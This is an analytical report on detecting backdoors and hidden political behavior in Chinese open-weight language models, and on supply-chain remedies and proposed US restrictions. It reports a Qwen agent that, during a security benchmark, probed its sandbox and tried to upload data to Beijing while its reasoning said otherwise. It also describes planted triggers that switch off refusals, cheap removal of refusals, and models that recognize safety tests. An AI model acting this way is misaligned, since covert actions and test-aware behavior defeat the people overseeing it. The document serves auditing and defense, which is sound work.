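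Independently trained models refuse different things, which can look like hidden behavior. Haselhorst and colleagues checked for this by comparing Llama 2 before and after its chat training, and sensitive Chinese topics did not stand out.

Comparisons can also miss behavior that both models share. If a Japanese model inherited Qwen's refusals, comparing it with Qwen might not reveal them. To find inherited censorship, an auditor needs a reference model from a different developer, and must then separate the censorship from the other differences between the two models. Comparing individual features, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did with Qwen and Llama, has the same difficulty.

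### Fixed phrases and political subjects

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested fixed phrases and political names on the same benchmark of about 800 backdoored models. They assumed the auditor had the weights and knew which behavior to worry about, but had no clean version of the model. In their most successful search, they added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts, for a total of about 3.6 million answers per model, and ranked the tokens by how often the behavior appeared.

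The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Hughes and colleagues had added the trigger to the list of candidates, so this measures how well the search picks out a listed trigger, not whether an auditor would think to list it. False alarms were common in models that misbehaved easily. One Qwen model was supposed to label harmful requests as unsafe, and 97% of the random tokens made it label them safe.

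Hughes and colleagues trained a model to stop refusing harmful requests when the prompt referred to Joe Biden with phrases such as "POTUS Joe". Phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the behavior, up to 97% of the time. An auditor who tried any prominent American politician would probably have noticed something unusual, but would have had trouble telling which one the attacker had chosen.

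The search failed for the behavior that most resembles political slant. Hughes and colleagues trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he was mentioned, without an added trigger phrase. For each of the six base models, the strongest version did this in 55% to 100% of its answers about him, and the models almost never showed the behavior when he was not mentioned. The researchers say this attack cannot be detected by a search over tokens or by anyone who does not already suspect that Musk is the target. Planting the behavior shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by up to 10% compared with clean copies, but an auditor would need a clean copy to see the shift.

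| Method | What the auditor needs | False alarms on clean models | Use on a broad political subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that questions the model (AuditBench) | Ability to send prompts, and for the best tools, control over their format | Not measured | Good if the behavior appears often |
| Scan for memorized examples (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Weights | 0 of 13 | Poor, because it looks for a recurring phrase |
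| Ranking of candidate tokens (Hughes and colleagues) | A known behavior and a list of candidates | Frequent in models that misbehave easily | Only for names on the list |
| Comparison of weights (Khilar) | Weights, the original model and about five harmless relatives | 0 of 6 | Untested |
| Comparison of activations (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Weights, a clean reference model and prompts near the subject | Sensitive Chinese subjects did not stand out in one control | The best fit, but weak on actual censorship |

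No method can guarantee that a model is free of backdoors. Khilar cites cryptographic proofs that some kinds of neural network can contain backdoors that no efficient examination of the weights would detect.

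## Supply-chain threats and the proposals to restrict Chinese models

Companies and governments have to choose models with no guarantee that the models are free of backdoors. On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report that proposes keeping Chinese models out of US government work. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republicans who chair the two committees, had been investigating American companies' use of these models since April.

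In the foreword, the chairmen compare Chinese AI with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

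### The committees' evidence and proposals

Three American companies gave the committees documents and briefings. Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot AI model. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

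DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. This is weak support for the comparison with Huawei, because crews had to take Huawei's equipment down from cell towers. The comparison is stronger for Composer 2, since customers can't replace a model they don't know they are using.

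Only the last of the report's five findings deals directly with how the models behave. The others cover adoption, price, the copying of American models' capabilities, and dependence on China. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the committees cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. That research is the most disputed evidence on hidden behavior. Because the report also has a classified annex, outsiders can't judge everything the chairmen relied on.

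Much of the other security evidence concerns misuse. The chairmen describe break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions this autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They also cite an estimate that $4,400 of work cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. These risks are serious, but in both cases the model does what its user wants.

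The report makes 12 recommendations. The ones that matter most for hidden behavior would have the government:

- build an American open-weight AI initiative;
- set a standard for recording where models come from, and require an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product;
- bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver process;
- bar them from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure;
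- evaluate Chinese models systematically.

American companies remain free to use the models, as a CNBC story quoted on Slashdot points out, although some government departments have banned DeepSeek.

### How widely developers use Chinese models

Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year before March 2026, according to the platform's spring report, which Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* cites. Meinhardt and colleagues put the share at 17.1% for the year to August 2025. The two years overlap by six months, so if total downloads were steady, the Chinese share must have averaged at least 48% between September 2025 and February 2026 for both figures to be right. That is possible, but the two sources may have counted downloads differently.

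Chinese models also handled more than 30% of the requests on OpenRouter. Neither figure measures how many people use the models. An automated system may download the same file every day, while a company can serve millions of customers from a single download. Spending doesn't measure use either, because Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing.

Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, while Alibaba itself had published 333 Qwen models by August 2025. Most Qwen models available for download therefore come from other developers.

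### Who could change a model's behavior

A model's developer is best able to plant hidden behavior, because it controls the training data, the scoring of answers and the final weights. Chinese developers have an obvious motive to train models to give approved political answers, which is to satisfy their regulator, but a much weaker motive for sabotage. Alibaba would gain little from a security hole in an American contractor's software, and it could lose its foreign customers if anyone proved it had planted the hole.

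Publishing the weights adds to that risk. A developer can quietly remove a backdoor from a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded, and researchers can keep examining those copies as their methods improve. They would probably miss a narrow trigger with today's methods. The documented cases consist of refusals, official answers and the disputed differences in code. Nobody has shown that a large developer planted a political backdoor.

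A government can have motives that a company lacks, such as espionage or preparation for war. Beijing already sets rules for how Chinese models answer political questions, and it could secretly order a developer to plant a backdoor that does more harm, though nobody has published evidence of such an order. Auditors would find this backdoor no easier to detect than one the developer planted on its own, but an employee could leak the order.

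The Chinese military also wants to use these models. IANS reports that a July tender for a cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and that another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. The committees point out that major American companies use some of the same model families. But the military's use of the models also gives Beijing a reason to avoid flaws that affect every user, since its own forces would be exposed to them. A flaw activated only by a trigger such as the name of a US agency would avoid that problem.

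The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) separates the Communist Party's direct use of AI systems from the risks of their spread abroad. It argues that widespread adoption can carry security flaws and the Party's ideology into foreign systems "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". That fits the evidence on political answers better than a theory of planned sabotage does. Adoption also gives China economic leverage. According to the committees, the latest licenses require some big businesses to negotiate their own agreements with developers, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. A company could keep running a version it had already downloaded but might lose access to newer ones.

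Someone outside the developer can upload an altered copy of a model. This takes little more than a Hugging Face account and enough computing power to retrain the model, which the $4,400 estimate for Zhipu's model suggests is affordable. A criminal might do this to plant insecure code, or a propagandist to slant answers. Investigators are more likely to catch this person than a dishonest developer because they can compare the copy with the original, provided they know which model it came from. PoisonGPT demonstrated the method, but as of September 2025 the security company Barracuda knew of no confirmed malicious case.

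People who seed training data have much less control. They can publish any number of slanted articles, but they can't decide which ones a developer keeps or how post-training changes the result. The articles are public, so researchers can find a campaign such as the Pravda network, but tracing a model's answer back to the campaign is difficult. Experiments show that state media can slant a model, and it appears to have slanted commercial models. There is no proof that anyone has deliberately changed a widely used model's weights this way. American developers collect text from the same web, so their models are exposed too.

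The company that hosts a model can change its behavior without touching the weights, by adding a filter or a system prompt. It can also substitute a cheaper compressed copy. DeepSeek's filters and Perplexity's 8-bit copy of R1-1776 are documented examples of such changes. A customer can detect many of them by asking a private copy of the model the same questions. The host can also record what users type. It may have ordinary motives for any of these practices, such as meeting legal duties or lowering costs. The committees acknowledge that hosting in the United States, as Airbnb does, substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China.

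### The Qwen model that tried to contact Beijing

On October 26, 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing. The report challenged the assumption that running a model on a company's own servers keeps its data inside the company.

KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) describes the model's task, which came from a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents that do a security analyst's job. The model had to write a rule for detecting malware that someone downloads into a computer's temporary folder and then runs. It wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools, but then listed the contents of the temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had, read the network settings and tried to upload a short test string. The upload failed because Cohere had cut the test environment off from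 the internet.

Constantin reports in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (2026) that this happened in fewer than one call in 100,000, and that the model wrote a normal detection rule when Cohere ran the same prompt again. Cohere calculates that a service handling 10 million agent turns a week could still have up to 100 such calls.

To look for the cause, Cohere wrote the start of a network command and let the model finish it hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of the completions, the command pointed to an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to steal credentials, but a model trained on cloud machines could have learned to contact that address for ordinary reasons.

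In another version, Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk. The share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, which is unsurprising because a download command needs an address. The figure for hosts on Cohere's watchlist, led by an Alibaba file service, rose from 0.5% to 23%. If these are all shares of total completions, the proportion of addresses on the watchlist only doubled, from about one in eight to one in four.

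Critics made the related objection that writing part of the command steers the model towards the behavior instead of measuring how often it occurs. Cohere replied that the original upload attempt involved no such help, and it released the raw records and a script for repeating the test. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), one early skeptic read the records and found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

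An accident of training is the more likely explanation. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated work environments and reward them for completing tasks. If many of those environments saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to do the same elsewhere, as Сизов explains in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (2026). The destination address also did not exist, according to Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026), and a spy would presumably have set up a working one. But Le Recul adds that someone else could claim the address, so data could still reach a stranger even if the model's behavior was accidental.

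Alibaba had not commented by October 27. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports that the company was not immediately available to answer questions outside business hours, and KIberblick reports that it did not answer queries from VentureBeat and The Register. Cohere says it cannot tell whether the behavior was deliberate. Cohere sells its own models to governments and would benefit if those governments became more suspicious of free Chinese models.

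Even if Cohere's observations are accurate, the behavior is not topic-conditional. The prompt involved no political subject or disfavored client, and Cohere did not compare matched prompts that differed only in subject or client. The model also needed tools to act, so a company can prevent the harm by blocking the connection. A firewall would not stop a model from giving a false account of Xinjiang.

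Auditors of political behavior can learn one thing from the incident: someone who monitored only the model's reasoning would have missed the upload. According to 林 (2026), in *加國 Cohere 揭露：阿里巴巴 AI 模型曾嘗試連線北京伺服器 引發資安疑慮*, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, was most disturbed that the reasoning gave no hint of what the model was about to do.

### What each remedy would stop

Signing a model file lets users detect later changes. A program reduces the file to a short number, called a hash, which would almost certainly change if even one weight did. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that the file is the one the key's owner signed. But it doesn't show what the owner trained the model to do, so a developer could sign a backdoored model.

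Users also have to check whose key was used to sign a model. Mithril Security could have signed PoisonGPT, its fake EleutherAI model, with its own key. Compressed copies are different files, so they need new signatures. Perplexity could honestly have signed its 8-bit model, but the signature would not have shown that the refusals had returned.

A bill of materials addresses a different problem, which is knowing which models a product contains. With one, Cursor's customers would have known about the Moonshot model, and a company could find every affected product after a flaw was discovered. It depends on suppliers knowing and disclosing what they used. A list of models also leaves out the training data, where a seeder plants material.

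| Remedy | Developer, or a government that controls it | Uploader of an altered copy | Seeder of training data | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed files | No protection | Good, if users check whose key it is | No protection | Little, because customers can't see which file is running |
| Bill of materials | Shows who is exposed | Little, because the uploader can lie | None, unless it covers data | Some, if the contract specifies the exact version |
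| Ban on Chinese models | Strong against Chinese developers, if it covers derivatives | Only for copies of Chinese models | Little, because models from every country use web text | Little, unless it also covers hosts |
| Testing in the place of use | Only for behavior tested | Better, if the original is available | Only for behavior tested | Good, if customers repeat the tests |
| Limits on network access and permissions | Stops uploads, not slanted answers | The same | The same | None on the host's own servers |

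A ban by country of origin is the only remedy in the table that removes a Chinese developer's influence without anyone having to detect it. To work, it must cover derivative models, so the government would have to decide whether Composer 2 is Chinese or American. A model's origin also doesn't reliably predict its behavior. Of the four Japanese derivatives that Ito and Takaguchi tested, only two had lost most of Qwen's political character. A rule that treats all four alike would either exclude models that no longer have the problem or admit models that still do.

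Governments also need to specify what they are banning. In October, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. Cohere has asked governments to clarify whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models running on government computers. A rule that removed only the app would protect data but would not change the political answers the model's weights produce.

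Testing a model on its actual job can catch a problem from any source, but only if the problem occurs during the tests. Rare behavior, such as the upload attempt, is hard to catch this way. Even if it happened once in every 100,000 calls, a tester would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Some models can also recognize tests. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It matters most for elaborate simulations, since a single question about Tiananmen looks the same whether a tester or a customer wrote it.

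Limiting what agents can do is the most dependable protection against harmful actions. 林 cites advice from OWASP, a software security group, to give agents narrow permissions, allow connections only to approved destinations and have people supervise important actions. These measures work whether a bad action came from sabotage or from careless training. They would not make the code an agent writes secure, so a company would still have to test that code before using it, whichever model wrote it.

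### The case for keeping the models

The committees themselves give the main argument for Chinese models, that the United States has no open-weight alternative that matches them on price and performance. The highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking they cite, behind six Chinese ones. A ban would therefore force many users to pay more or accept a weaker model. Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quotes Chinese industry experts who call the inquiry political and warn of higher costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious side in the dispute, but the warning about costs follows from the committees' own evidence.

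Low prices are also why some critics don't trust companies to manage the risk. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said that companies and utilities will ignore security to save money. If he is right, that is a good reason for binding rules on power grids and defense contracts, but a weaker reason to stop a delivery company from using Qwen to summarize customer complaints.

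Published weights also allow audits that closed models do not. Researchers could separate R1's own censorship from DeepSeek's filters only because DeepSeek published the weights. Cohere could run Qwen without an internet connection and let its critics repeat the test. A downloaded model stays the same, so testers can retest it years later with a better method. With a closed American model, outsiders usually see only the answers, and the company can change the model between tests. An agency that replaced a Chinese open-weight model with a closed one might reduce its exposure to Beijing but lose most of its ability to look for hidden behavior.

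This advantage is limited because auditors rarely get the training data, they have often missed narrow triggers in experiments, and nobody has examined most of the 113,000 Qwen derivatives. It also applies to open weights in general, so an equally capable American open-weight model would permit the same audits. That makes the committees' proposal to build one easier to defend than a broad ban.

Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, takes a position between a ban and unrestricted use. Bot Mutiny reports that Zhang told TechCrunch he did not want "full regulation" of open-weight models and that companies should treat them like any other program from the internet. For political behavior, that would mean testing the exact compressed copy a company plans to run, in its customers' languages and with its actual clients' names. The committees' proposed waiver process could require the same tests of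 any Chinese model that a federal agency wanted to keep.
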